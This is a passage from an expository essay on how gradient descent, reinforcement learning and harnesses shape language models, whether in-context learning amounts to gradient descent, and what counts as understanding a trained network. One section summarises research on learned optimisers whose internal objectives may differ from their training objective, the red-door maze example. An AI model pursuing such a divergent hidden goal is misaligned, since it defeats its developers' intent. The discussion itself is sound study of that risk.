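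People sometimes present reinforcement learning as an alternative to gradient descent, but in these models it is a way of choosing which gradient to follow. The model writes several answers and a checker scores them. In its simplest form, the update for each answer is

new parameters = old parameters + step size × (reward − average reward) × gradient of the log-probability of the answer

The plus sign appears because the aim is now to increase something. Suppose a model has one parameter, w, and gives the right answer with probability 1/(1 + e⁻ʷ), which is 0.5 at w = 0. A right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, so the average is 0.5, and the step size is 1. If the model answers correctly, the gradient is 0.5 and the reward is 0.5 above average, so w rises by 0.5 × 0.5, to 0.25. If it answers wrongly, both values are −0.5, so w again rises to 0.25. Either way, the probability of a right answer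 rises to about 0.56.

*DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes this kind of training at scale. The developers gave problems with checkable answers to a language model that had learned only to predict text, and rewarded correct results and a required format. The model's score on AIME 2024, a demanding American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. Its answers also grew longer, and it began to re-examine its earlier steps. The developers also tried a tree search like AlphaGo Zero's but abandoned it, because text has far more possible continuations than a board game and they found it hard to train a network to judge unfinished answers.

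Here gradient descent trained a model to do something close to what Minsky called thinking. The only outside machinery was a loop that fed the model's words back to it and a checker needed only in training. This is better evidence against the component view than the Go and chess results, because the strategy for exploring a problem also came from training. But the need for a checker limits how far the result generalises, since many worthwhile problems have no quick test for a right answer.

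### The same model in two harnesses

Developers usually surround a language model with a harness, software that gives it tasks, carries out its actions and controls how much of its earlier work it can see. The harness can greatly affect how well the model performs. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a September 2026 result from the ARC Prize Foundation, which tested the model in unfamiliar game-like environments where a player has to work out the rules and the goal by acting. Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's Standard harness and 99.9% with one that used OpenAI's own features for managing context, the material the model can see.

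Since the model was the same, the extra 37 points came from the way the software handled its context, so the 99.9% can't be attributed to the network alone. Minsky would have recognised the problem of choosing what to keep when a long game produces more observations than a player can usefully keep in view.

The 62.7% score also measures the network together with software, because the Standard harness is software too, and it may suit Astra less. If OpenAI trained the model to work with its own context features, then under the Standard harness the model ran without a tool it had learned to use, and part of the difference in scores comes from training. The comparison also doesn't show that the harness solved the puzzles, since managing context doesn't by itself reveal the rules of a game. The foundation sensibly uses the Standard figure to compare models from different companies, but a company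 that wants a job done will care about how the model and harness perform together.

We can't know from one model and one benchmark how often a harness makes this much difference. But this case shows that the question "can the network do it?" is incomplete unless we also specify the software the network runs in.

### LeCun's and Chollet's doubts

Yann LeCun, who helped develop the networks that transformed computer vision, thinks language models are the wrong thing to train. In September 2026 the magazine Alliancy reported his view that they are "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. One of his best-known arguments is that their errors build up. If every token has a probability e of taking an answer irrecoverably off course, an answer of n tokens stays on course with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. With e at 1% and n at 1,000, that probability is about 1 in 23,000.

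The formula's arithmetic is right, but its assumption that errors are independent and permanent is doubtful. A reasoning model can detect and correct a bad step, and reinforcement learning rewards it for doing so. Models now produce correct proofs and programs that run to many thousands of tokens, which would be almost impossible at any error rate of that order. LeCun's argument applies better to tasks where mistakes can't be detected from the text.

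LeCun's other main objection is that language gives a model a poor grasp of the physical world, and that the model has no proper means of predicting what its actions would do. *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022) sets out his alternative. Separate modules perceive, hold short-term memory, predict the world, judge how desirable an outcome is and propose actions, and another module configures them for the task. The system plans by looking for actions whose predicted outcome is desirable. Like Minsky, LeCun wants people to choose the main parts of the mind, but he would have gradient descent train most of what goes inside them. Defenders of language models can reply that many current models also learn from images and from acting through software. They can add that Sutton's history is a reason to doubt designs whose modules people choose in advance, though neither reply shows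 that current training will produce good physical judgement.

François Chollet, who created the original ARC benchmark and co-founded the ARC Prize, defined intelligence in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) as efficiency in acquiring new skills, given what a system already knows and has experienced. By this definition, a system trained on enough similar tasks can be very skilled without being very intelligent. He has described a language model as a store of small learned programs that it can retrieve and apply but has trouble recombining for new problems. His remedy is program synthesis, in which a system searches for a new program to fit each problem, guided by a trained network. In 2025 he co-founded a company, Ndea, to pursue this approach.

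When OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on the first version of ARC in December 2024, Chollet accepted it as a real advance in adapting to new tasks. He speculated that o3 searched through possible chains of reasoning, much as AlphaGo Zero searched through moves. Nat McAleese of OpenAI said that o3's predecessor, o1, was "just" a language model trained with reinforcement learning, and that o3 came from doing more of it. If McAleese is right, Chollet was correct that fitting patterns in text hadn't been enough, but the missing ability came from further gradient descent and more computation per answer, without a separate program synthesiser. Chollet can still object that these systems need far more experience than a person does to acquire a comparable skill. A high benchmark score doesn't answer that objection, because it measures what a system can do after training and not how much experience it needed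 to get there.

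## Does gradient descent also run inside trained networks?

A network with fixed parameters could still run gradient descent on some of the intermediate values in its forward pass. These values change with every input, and they could act as the parameters of a small, temporary model. Gradient descent would then be part of how the network works as well as how people trained it.

### Learned optimisers

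Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, asked when training might produce a network that is itself an optimiser. They define an optimiser as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. They call a trained network that does this a mesa-optimiser, from the Greek for "below". "Learned optimiser" means the same thing.

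Whether a system counts as an optimiser depends on what happens inside it, not on how good its results are. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle, but it isn't an optimiser, because its designer did the searching. Likewise, training optimises image classifiers for low error, but Hubinger and colleagues think the classifiers generally don't optimise anything themselves. A network that predicted the results of several plans and picked the best would be an optimiser. It might do this by tree search, so a learned optimiser need not use gradient descent.

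Nobody writes a learned optimiser's objective, so it may differ from the one used in training. Suppose training rewards an agent for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red. The agent might learn to plan routes to doors or to red things, and nobody could tell which until it entered a maze with blue doors.

In 2019, some of the clearest examples of networks with an internal optimiser had one that researchers built in by hand. In-context learning was a later candidate for an optimiser that arose through training.

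### One gradient step as attention

In-context learning is when a model gets better at a task from examples in its input, with no change to its parameters. For example, a language model given a few invented words and their translations can then use those words in a sentence. Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2023) proposed in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* that transformers do this by using gradient descent to fit a small model to the examples.

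Suppose the input contains N pairs of numbers, each an input xᵢ with its target yᵢ, followed by a new input x whose target is missing. The small model is y = wx, and its loss is

L(w) = (1/2N) × Σ (wxᵢ − yᵢ)²

where Σ means "add up over the examples". The slope of this loss is (1/N) × Σ (wxᵢ − yᵢ)xᵢ. At w = 0 it is −(1/N) × Σ yᵢxᵢ, so one gradient step of size η gives

w = (η/N) × Σ yᵢxᵢ

and the prediction for the new input is

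wx = (η/N) × Σ yᵢ(xᵢx)

An attention head computes a query for the current token, and a key and a value for each token it can draw on. It multiplies the query by each key to get a score, then adds up the values in proportion to their scores. Standard transformers first pass the scores through a function called softmax, which makes them positive and sum to one. Linear attention skips this step, so its output is a constant times Σ valueᵢ × (keyᵢ × query). If the keys are the example inputs, the values are the targets, the query is the new input and the constant is η/N, this output equals the prediction after one gradient step.

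For the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4), the query 3 and a step size of 0.4, one step of gradient descent from zero gives w = 0.2 × (2 × 1 + 4 × 2) = 2, which predicts 2 × 3 = 6. Linear attention computes the scores 1 × 3 = 3 and 2 × 3 = 6, then 0.2 × (2 × 3 + 4 × 6), which is also 6. The attention layer computes the prediction directly from the examples, without computing w.

Several layers can take several steps, because each layer can also update the examples. With a step size of 0.2, the first step gives w = 1 and a prediction of 3. The layer subtracts this w's predictions from the targets, which leaves the examples (1, 1) and (2, 2). The next layer takes a step on these updated examples and raises the prediction by 1.5 to 4.5, and a third layer raises it to 5.25. Ordinary gradient descent with the same step size gives the same predictions.

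### What small transformers learn

The algebra shows that a transformer could work this way, but training might not produce one that does. To test this, von Oswald and colleagues trained a single layer of linear attention on regression problems. Each problem had ten examples. Each input was a list of ten numbers between −1 and 1, and the targets came from a random linear rule that changed with each problem. They then compared the trained layer with one whose parameters they had set by hand to take one gradient step, using the best step size they could find.

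The layers had the same loss and made almost the same predictions. Their parameters also matched after a correction for scale, and a layer with the average of the two sets did equally well. The two layers also failed in the same way on inputs larger than those used in training. The toy example shows why. A layer with a step size of 0.4 works for (1, 2) and (2, 4), but given (2, 4) and (3, 6) it arrives at w = 5.2 and predicts 15.6 for the query 3, though the right answer is still 6.

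This is strong evidence about a very small network. The match is partly due to how little a linear layer can do. One gradient step from zero multiplies inputs by targets and adds up the products, which is about the simplest way to use the examples. Training may have found that formula because few other useful ones were available. The layer also probably doesn't fit Hubinger's definition of an optimiser, since it compares no candidates and never evaluates a loss.

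Deeper networks did better than the same number of plain gradient steps. Von Oswald and colleagues matched them with a variant they named GD++, which repeatedly transforms the inputs so that a single step size works better across all directions. For a five-layer network, this required a separate step size and transformation setting at each layer, or ten adjustable numbers in total. The behaviour matched almost perfectly, but averaging the parameters no longer worked. A method with ten adjustable numbers is also easier to fit to a network than one fixed in advance.

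With standard softmax attention, the trained networks resembled gradient descent less closely. A single softmax head takes a weighted average of its values, so in the toy example it can only produce something between 2 and 4 unless a later operation rescales the result. *In-Context Linear Regression Demystified* (2025) finds that one softmax head learns roughly to average the targets of examples similar to the query. Several heads together instead learn a gradient descent predictor. They keep their scores close to zero, where softmax is nearly linear, and their outputs cancel the unwanted part. *Self-Attention as a Covariance Readout* (2026) proves that, under certain assumptions about the data, even a single softmax head's output can align with one gradient step as the context grows. But the proof uses parameters chosen for the purpose, and the 2025 result suggests that training doesn't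 necessarily find them.

The derivation also assumes that w begins at zero, which is a sensible guess only if the true values of w average zero across tasks. If w were usually close to 2, a good learner would start there and predict about 6 for the query 3 before seeing any examples. Xie, Yuan and colleagues (2025) show in *The Initialization Determines Whether In-Context Learning Is Gradient Descent* that ordinary linear attention is then less accurate than one gradient step from a good starting point. Adding attention heads helps only until there is one more head than input dimensions. A gap still remains, but giving the layer a trainable initial guess closes it.

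### From regression to sequences

In these experiments, researchers trained the networks specifically to learn from labelled examples, whereas language models learn only to predict what comes next. In *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023) moved closer to that case by training transformers to predict the next observation in simulated sequences. In the simplest sequences, a fixed but unknown matrix turns each observation into the next.

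Such a sequence contains no labelled pairs, so the network has to make them by matching each observation with the one before. The researchers found that trained networks do this, because a linear formula could recover the previous observation almost perfectly from the first layer's output at the current position. Later layers could then treat each pair as an example of the unknown rule. On a range of synthetic tasks, the networks' predictions were consistent with gradient-based fitting. Some of these networks were full transformers with softmax attention.

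In their account, however, many of the layers prepare the data instead of taking gradient steps, so that a single step at the end comes close to the best possible fit. In the toy example, this would mean calculating the step size from the inputs, as 2/(1² + 2²) = 0.4, instead of storing it. For (2, 4) and (3, 6), the same calculation gives 2/13, and one step again reaches w = 2. This fixes the failure on larger inputs, but a statistician would call the method least squares, the standard way to fit a line, and might see no reason to mention gradient descent.

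Optimisation can also occur through chain of thought, in which a model writes out intermediate steps. *Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent with Chain of Thought* (2025) studies a one-layer linear model whose task is to output the regression weights themselves. Each reasoning step serves as one iteration, so the layer can improve its estimate repeatedly. *Transformers with CoT Discover Heavy-Ball Acceleration Through Training* (2026) reports that a model of this kind learns a faster method, which adds some of the previous step to the current one. The estimates appear in the output, so an observer can watch them improve, but the setting is still linear regression with linear attention.

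### Do language models do this?

Much of what people call in-context learning in a language model may not be learning in this sense. When someone writes "dog: chien, house: maison, bread:", the examples only show which task to do, because the model already learned the French for bread during training. In the regression experiments, the task is always the same and the examples contain everything the network needs to find the answer. The idea that a network fits a small model internally by gradient descent explains the regression experiments more naturally than the translation example.

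Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, distinguish the claim that some parameters would make a transformer do gradient descent from the claim that ordinary pretraining produces such parameters. They point out that at the size of LLaMA-7B, a language model from Meta, the hand-made construction needs key and query matrices in which more than 99.99% of entries are zero, while the model's real matrices are far less sparse. This is weaker evidence than it seems because, as von Oswald and colleagues note, only certain products of the matrices have to match, so a layer could take the same gradient step with matrices that contain hardly any zeros.

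A better objection is that the order of the examples in a prompt can change a model's predictions. Order makes no difference to gradient descent on a whole batch, which adds up the contributions of all the examples. When Shen and colleagues shuffled eight examples in LLaMA-7B's prompt, its predictions on a news classification task changed. This rules out an exact match with full-batch gradient descent, but not with a version that takes one example at a time, since order can matter there.

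Dai and colleagues (2023) made the boldest claim about real language models, that GPT models implicitly fine-tune themselves as they process examples. They compared showing a model examples with fine-tuning it on them (training it a little further) and reported that both changed the model's internal values in similar ways. Deutch, Magar and colleagues (2023), in *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited*, repeated the comparison with the same 1.3-billion-parameter model and found serious problems.

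One problem was that Dai and colleagues, when measuring similarity, rescaled the internal values to a standard length before calculating how much they had changed. Deutch and colleagues show that this makes unrelated changes look alike. Two random changes of a suitable size score 0.25, where 0 means no relation and 1 means the same direction. Without the rescaling, the average score across six classification tasks fell from 0.187 to 0.102.

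The lack of an untrained baseline was a more serious problem. An untrained transformer can't learn from examples, so any similarity it shows must have some other cause. On one set of film reviews, an untrained network scored 0.18 and the trained one 0.17, and the untrained networks scored slightly higher overall. The trained model did better on three of five tasks on a corrected measure of where attention goes, so training may make some difference. But the scores are low for two procedures that are supposed to be the same.

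The structure of a forward pass also gives reason to doubt that it fine-tunes the whole network. Backpropagation sends information from later layers to earlier ones, but in a forward pass each layer can use only what earlier layers have computed. Deutch and colleagues therefore tried a form of gradient descent in which each layer makes its own prediction and is updated without information from later layers. The average similarity rose from 0.102 to 0.167, which is still low, and they couldn't rule out irrelevant causes for the increase.

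These results count against gradient descent on the language model itself, but they leave open whether some of its attention heads fit a small temporary model, which is what the regression experiments are about. In the only direct test of language models in the study by Xie and colleagues, adding an initial guess to the prompt reduced the errors of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B when they rated how similar two sentences were. This doesn't settle the question, because a rough answer in the prompt could help a model for many reasons. *In-Context Optimization for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), which applies the theory to models that look up documents, treats the multi-step version as a guide and not as "a literal claim about frozen LLM computation".

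### Context as a change of weights

Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, prove something that does apply to transformers with standard attention. In each block of a transformer, an attention layer passes its output to a small feedforward network, which begins by multiplying it by a matrix W. Let a be the attention output without some piece of context, and let d be the change when the context is present. The block computes W(a + d). The same result would come from leaving out the context and changing W by

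ΔW = (Wd)aᵀ / |a|²

where aᵀ is a written as a row and |a| is its length. If W, a and d are single numbers, say 2, 3 and 1.5, the block with context computes 2 × 4.5 = 9. The formula gives ΔW = 1, and the changed block without context computes 3 × 3 = 9. In a real network ΔW is a matrix of rank one, meaning that all its rows are multiples of a single list of numbers. In a ten-layer transformer trained on linear regression, the two calculations agreed to about one part in a million.

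The identity doesn't show that a language model rewrites its weights as it reads. It would hold for almost any network, including networks with random parameters, which can't learn from examples, and networks without attention. The change in W also depends on the token the model is processing, so a context generally doesn't correspond to a single set of updated weights that the model could learn once and reuse. Dherin and colleagues say that the alternative computation is "never performed on the hardware".

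They also show that, as the context grows, the successive changes in W can be written as gradient descent steps. As they acknowledge, this follows from algebra alone, because any sequence of changes can be written that way. For example, if a bank balance b rises by 50, we can define a loss of −50b, whose slope is −50, and call the rise a gradient step of size 1. Because we chose the loss to fit the change, we can't use it to explain why the money arrived.

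Describing a mechanism includes saying what would happen if someone altered one of its parts. When Gurnee and colleagues erased the counting curve in Claude 3.5 Haiku, its line breaks went wrong. Researchers can't run the same test on ΔW, because the forward pass never computes it.

The equivalence is still useful. In the regression experiments, the implied weight changes pointed in much the same direction as those from ordinary fine-tuning on the same examples, which the algebra doesn't guarantee. This suggests that the trained network had found something relevant to the task, though two good methods for the same problem might well produce similar weight changes. The researchers also approximated the effect of a context with one fixed change of weights, which might eventually remove the need to process long prompts repeatedly. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context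 Learning* (Innocenti and Achour, 2025) extends the result to every position in the input and to later blocks, but again tests it only on simple regression.

### Systems that optimise at inference by design

Engineers don't have to wait for training to produce an inner optimiser. They can build one in.

Some attention layers run gradient descent on a small scale. Von Oswald and colleagues describe a layer called Delta-Net as always taking one gradient step per token on a small temporary model. With a step size of 0.2 and a loss of half the squared error, the example (1, 2) moves w from 0 to 0.4. The prediction for (2, 4) is then 0.8, the error is 3.2, and w moves to 1.68. The computer stores and uses these values of w, unlike the implied weight changes in Dherin's theorem. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next, a language model released in 2025, uses a descendant of Delta-Net in three of every four layers.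 The follow-up study also introduced a "mesa-layer", which solves the least-squares problem outright at each token instead of taking gradual steps.

Test-time training goes further by changing the network's parameters during inference. Akyürek, Damani and colleagues used it on Chollet's ARC puzzles in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning* (2024). Each puzzle comes with a few worked examples. The researchers held out each example in turn as a practice question, added transformed copies, and used gradient descent to train a small set of extra parameters for that puzzle alone. With this training, an 8-billion-parameter language model solved 53% of the public validation puzzles. Test-time training raised accuracy to as much as six times that of ordinary fine-tuned models.

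Tandon, Dalal and colleagues apply the idea to long documents in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (2025). Their model keeps training on next-token prediction as it reads, so its parameters store some of what it has read. In tests with 3-billion-parameter models, which are small by current standards, it benefited from longer contexts about as much as a transformer that attends to the whole context, and it ran 2.7 times as fast at 128,000 tokens.

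Energy-based models use gradient descent to find an answer while the network's parameters stay fixed. The network takes an input and a candidate answer and outputs a single number, called the energy, which is low when the two fit together. The software starts with a guess and repeatedly adjusts it to lower the energy. For example, suppose the energy is (y − 2x)², where x is the input and y is the answer. If x is 3 and the first guess is y = 0, gradient descent with a step size of 0.25 gives 3, 4.5 and 5.25, approaching the lowest-energy answer, 6. LeCun's proposed architecture would choose its actions in a similar way.

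With this approach, a model can put more computation into a hard question by taking more steps. In *Energy-Based Transformers are Scalable Learners and Thinkers* (2025), Gladstone and colleagues report that extra computation at inference improved such models on language tasks by 29% more than it improved standard transformers. They also found that performance rose up to 35% faster with scale during training. Their models were much smaller than commercial ones, so it isn't clear that either advantage would hold at commercial scale.

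### Which forms of the builder-only claim survive?

Small linear transformers learn during training to compute gradient steps. Whether large language models contain anything similar is unknown. The work on in-context learning gives no reason to think that the training procedure is still running when a chatbot answers.

Even in the small transformers, the inner and outer procedures are different. Training adjusts the attention parameters over thousands of steps to reduce error across many tasks, while the inner step fits a temporary w to the examples in one input. A person could also set the layer's parameters by hand instead of training them, and the layer would still answer 6 to the toy problem. So how a network was made is still different from how it works, even when both involve gradient descent.

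Test-time training is harder to fit into the view that gradient descent only builds the network. Gradient descent changes the same kind of parameters before release and while the system is answering, so it is part of how the whole system solves a problem. But we can know that a model took some gradient steps on a puzzle without knowing how the updated network solves it.

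## What would count as understanding a trained network?

Someone who claims to understand a trained network may mean that they can predict what it will do, explain the mechanism behind its behavior, control it, or describe it briefly enough for a person to hold the whole description in mind.

A person can manage any one of these without the others. Suppose an office uses a neural network as its spam filter. A receptionist who has watched it for a year can usually guess which messages it will block, but she doesn't know how it works, can't change it, and couldn't put her hunches into words. An engineer records every multiplication by which it blocked one particular message. The record is a complete explanation of that decision, but it runs to millions of lines. It doesn't show him what the filter will do with tomorrow's email, or how to make it block less without letting in much more spam.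 A manager finds a slider that makes the filter stricter or more lenient, so she can control how much it blocks without knowing which messages it will catch or why. The office handbook says that the filter "blocks messages like the ones people have reported". This is true and easy to remember, but it doesn't specify which similarities matter, so it is little help in predicting, explaining or changing what the filter does.

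Anyone with a copy of the filter can also predict what it will do by running it, so a prediction shows understanding only if it comes from something other than the network.

### Is accurate prediction enough?

The linguist Noam Chomsky thinks accurate prediction is not enough for understanding. At a symposium at MIT in 2011, he complained that computational cognitive science had adopted a new notion of success that "interprets success as approximating unanalyzed data". In a transcript on the linguistics blog Language Log, he compares this to studying how bees communicate without doing bee scientists' complex experiments. Someone who filmed enough bees might predict their flights well and still not know what bees communicate by dancing. According to the introduction to an interview on chomsky.info (2012), the approach reminded him of behaviourism, the school of psychology that studied behaviour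 and avoided theories about the mind.

Peter Norvig, in *On Chomsky and the Two Cultures of Statistical Learning*, replied that engineering success is evidence that a model has something right, though it isn't the measure of science. He also tested one of Chomsky's best-known examples. In 1957 Chomsky had pointed out that "colorless green ideas sleep furiously" is grammatical and the same words in reverse order are not, though English speakers had encountered neither. Norvig trained a crude statistical model on books published between 1800 and 1954, and it rated the grammatical order about 10,000 times as probable as the reverse. Word statistics can therefore distinguish the two sentences, but this doesn't answer the complaint about insight, because we can't learn from the ratio what makes a sentence grammatical.

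Norvig accepts that accuracy and insight can conflict, and gives an example from spelling. In a sample of a trillion words, the rule "I before E" is right 79% of the time. Adding "except after C" lowers this to 75%, because of words such as "science" and "ancient". A table of the frequencies of all four-letter sequences could be far more accurate, but it would not concisely explain how English spelling works. That explanation would require a model that included sounds, syllables and the language each word came from.

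In another of Norvig's examples, every judge on the US Supreme Court shakes hands with every other. With n judges, there are n(n − 1)/2 handshakes. A table of the answers for zero to nine judges describes the same function, so Norvig counts the formula and the table as the same theory. He prefers the formula only for other reasons, such as its usefulness if Congress adds a judge. But that is a large difference, because the table has no entry for ten judges, while the formula gives the answer, 45. Testing both on zero to nine judges would not have revealed this.

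The statistician Leo Breiman had made the case for prediction in *Statistical Modeling* (2001), ten years before the symposium. He estimated that 98% of statisticians began by assuming a model of how nature produced their data. The other 2% used whatever algorithm predicted best, such as a decision tree or a neural network, without assuming it resembled nature. Breiman joined the minority while working as a consultant. In one project, he had to detect chlorine in chemical compounds from their mass spectra, which record the weights of the fragments a compound splits into. After training on 25,000 compounds, a decision tree that drew on 1,500 yes-or-no questions reached 95% accuracy on 5,000 test compounds.

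Breiman's main objection to the majority was that conclusions from a fitted model describe the model, and may be wrong about nature if the model imitates nature badly. These errors can be hard to detect even when the model is simple and easy to interpret. In a simulation with seven variables, the standard tests failed to reject a straight-line model until the true relationship was extremely curved. Breiman also warned that several models may fit the same data equally well but give different explanations of how the data were produced.

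Breiman and Chomsky can both be right. A readable model explains nothing if it predicts badly, but predicting well may not be enough to explain anything. Neural networks also have the problem Breiman described, where several different models are equally good, as with the two versions of y = abx.

In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (2022), the philosopher Emily Sullivan argues that scientists can often learn about the world from a model they can't interpret. The main limit is "link uncertainty", a lack of evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon. Doctors have good independent evidence that the look of a mole is related to whether it is cancerous, so an opaque network that classifies photographs of moles can still add to their understanding. A network meant to detect people's sexual orientation from their faces lacked such evidence, and reading its weights wouldn't have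 supplied it.

Sullivan's argument is about using a network to understand the world, which is different from understanding the network but partly depends on it. Nguyen, in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), mentions image classifiers that recognise cows much more readily on grass than on a beach. We have excellent evidence that cows have a distinctive shape, but that evidence doesn't support the classifier's answers if the classifier is relying on the grass. Someone has to test the network or look inside it to find out whether it is.

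### The recipe and the trained network

In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) conclude that, for now, we best understand a network through its architecture, objective and learning rule, because its code is short and nobody can interpret its millions of trained weights. The architecture, objective and learning rule fit on a few pages, students can learn them, and researchers can alter them to build networks for other tasks. The trained weights are of little use beyond the task the network already performs.

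The argument relies on compactness, which Lillicrap and Kording regard as necessary, at least so far, for any meaningful understanding. There are 255,168 possible games of tic-tac-toe, but a player who follows three rules will never lose. Nobody has found a similarly short set of rules for Go. People have long tried to teach the game in books, but any small set of rules leaves out others that still matter a great deal. A network that plays Go well has to reflect this complexity, and a system as broadly capable as a person should be even harder to compress.

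Lillicrap and Kording attribute the difficulty of understanding trained networks to the world the networks learn about. We can't deduce from any principle that balloons are made of rubber or foil, or that clowns often hold them, so a system that knows about balloons has to store such facts. Lillicrap and Kording report that researchers could not readily compress networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, below about 100,000 parameters. Even the compressed networks were not readable in any useful sense.

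This is a good argument that a complete description of a capable network will be long, but a weaker one against a short description of how the network works. An encyclopedia contains many facts that no principle could generate, but anyone can quickly learn how to look something up. A network may likewise combine many stored facts with procedures short enough to describe, and the character counter in Claude 3.5 Haiku is one such procedure. Lillicrap and Kording allow for this, since they think researchers may one day find an "intermediate language" good enough to write a powerful network directly, without training it. They doubt that it would resemble the physics of gases, where temperature and pressure summarise countless atoms, because the atoms of a gas are interchangeable and each brain cell may be unique.

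The short recipe is also an incomplete explanation because it leaves out the data. *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of the Visual System* (2020) points out that the dataset is not compact at all, and raises the question of whether a description of how vision works would have to include the whole of ImageNet. The code alone can't explain how a network recognises a cat, because the same code trained only on chest X-rays would produce a network that couldn't tell cats from dogs.

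Someone can understand every line of the code without understanding what happens when it runs, as DeepSeek's engineers found when their loss spiked. How much of training a theory could predict is a separate question.

Gyges is more pessimistic and predicts that, as systems improve, they will in some cases become impossible to explain. If a network were as efficient as possible, the only correct explanation of it would be the whole network. The compression results suggest that real networks have been far from this limit, since researchers could considerably shrink image classifiers with millions of parameters. A shorter explanation can also be useful and roughly right even if it isn't exact.

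### A chip that engineers already understood

Even if a short account of a network exists, researchers need methods that can find it. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tested the methods of neuroscience on a device that engineers already understood, the MOS 6502 processor. The Apple I computer used this chip, and Atari's early games console used a nearly identical version. Another team had photographed the chip under a microscope and reconstructed its wiring, so Jonas and Kording could simulate all 3,510 of its transistors, the switches that do the computing. They had the simulated chip run the opening seconds of three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. They treated each game as a behaviour and a transistor switching on as a neuron firing.

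Students of electrical engineering learn a good explanation of how a chip works. The chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out, for example by adding two stored numbers. The part that adds is made of smaller adders, which are made of logic gates, which are made of transistors. Jonas and Kording wanted to know whether the standard methods would lead to a description like this.

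| Method | Result on the chip | What engineers know |
|---|---|---|
| Sort transistors by their connections | several "types" of transistor | there is only one physical type |
| Disable one transistor at a time | some transistors are essential to a single game | no transistor is specialised for a game |
| Compare each transistor's activity with the brightness of the latest pixel | a few transistors follow brightness closely | the examples shown have no direct role in setting brightness |
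| Average the activity in each region | rhythms much like those in brain recordings | the rhythms are by-products of the computation |
| Test whether activity in one region helps to predict later activity in another | some real influences between regions, but others missing | the missing influences exist too |
| Summarise all the activity in six patterns | some patterns follow the chip's clock and its read-write signal | both signals are real, but they reveal little about how the chip processes information |

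Disabling a part can show that a behaviour depends on it without showing what the part does. Jonas and Kording forced each transistor permanently on and checked whether each of three games still drew its first picture. Disabling 1,565 of the transistors this way made no difference, while disabling any of another 1,560 made all three games fail. A further 186 transistors each stopped exactly one game. These belong to general-purpose parts such as adders, which one game may need in its opening moments when the others don't, but a researcher who knew only the test results might have concluded that some of them were specific to Donkey Kong.

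These methods give results that look much the same on a brain, but nobody can check those results against the right answer, so a known system makes a good test. The chip should also have been the easier case, since it has few parts, no randomness and a clear design. If a method misleads people about the chip, they need a specific reason to trust it on a brain.

The experiment has limits, most of which Jonas and Kording acknowledge. They used the methods naively, and a chip differs from a brain in many ways. Each game also exercises many functions at once. They would have learned more by disabling transistors while the chip repeated a single operation. If they had suspected that it contained adders, they could have looked for one. The results are therefore evidence against collecting data and running standard analyses without a good hypothesis. They don't show that a complex machine is beyond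 understanding, since engineers understand this one very well.

### Checking an account when nobody knows the answer

Researchers can record and change every value in a trained network, as they can in the simulated chip. But, as with the brain, they have no known correct explanation to check their findings against.

Lindsay (2022), in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, sees this ignorance as an advantage. Researchers who already know the answer may steer an analysis towards it without noticing. If they test methods only on tidy examples, they may also end up with ones that find only the kinds of mechanism they expected. Instead of checking a method against a known answer, she proposes using it to produce a hypothesis about how the network works, then running an experiment that could prove the hypothesis wrong, since a plausible explanation can still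 be false.

A neuroscientist can attribute a puzzling result to signals from a part of the brain that she didn't record, but researchers who study an artificial network can record everything. If they still can't explain a result, they need better methods of analysis. Lindsay cites studies of such networks in which units' strong preferences for one kind of input mattered much less than expected and were sometimes associated with worse performance. These findings undermined a long-standing assumption that a brain cell with a strong preference must be important for the task.

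A feeling of understanding is no substitute for such tests. Lindsay quotes the philosopher Carl Craver, who warned that "the pleasure of understanding is often indistinguishable from the pleasure of misunderstanding".

Experiments can mislead too, because a wrong hypothesis may pass the few tests researchers think of. It therefore makes sense to also test methods on networks whose algorithm is already known. Researchers can set a network's parameters by hand, as von Oswald and colleagues did with their attention layer, and check whether a method recovers the algorithm. Failure on such a small, simple network is a good reason to distrust the method, although success doesn't guarantee that it will work on a large trained one.

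### How to judge a claim of progress

Nguyen separates three kinds of rigour. Conceptual rigour means using clear terms, epistemic rigour means establishing scientific knowledge, and operational rigour means making systems work reliably. He argues that in AI, operational rigour often takes the place of understanding, since developers rely on tests where other engineers could rely on theory. An email filter that passes thorough tests may be safe to install, but the tests don't explain how it works.

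Nguyen judges scientific knowledge by whether findings are reproducible, predictable and explainable. He thinks explanation is difficult partly because researchers often can't tell whether to attribute a behaviour to individual neurons, interactions between layers, the course of training or the data. Engineers can analyse the 6502 microprocessor level by level, but deep learning has no agreed levels of this kind. Several explanations may also fit the same behaviour, and researchers often propose them only after seeing it. He suggests that some networks may have no short description that a person could follow, in which case scientists might have to expect less of their explanations.

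If that is so, researchers should give up only brevity. An account too long for anyone to remember could still make correct predictions and support useful changes to the network. So it is best to judge a claim of progress separately on its accuracy on new cases, its success in interventions, its coverage and its brevity.

Researchers should test an account's accuracy by using it to predict what the network will do on inputs that weren't used to form the account. The more those inputs differ from the original ones, the better the test, as the tenth judge shows. Predicting an odd failure is especially convincing, as when Gurnee and colleagues worked out that inserting "@@" would disrupt Haiku's line breaks.

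In an intervention, researchers change the part of the network that the account identifies. The network's behaviour should then change as they predicted, and unrelated behaviour should stay the same. Merely breaking a behaviour isn't enough, as the example of the Donkey Kong transistors shows. Gurnee and colleagues had better evidence, because they could change Haiku's line breaks by swapping one character count for another. Control without a hypothesis, as with the manager's slider, is useful but shows little about the mechanism.

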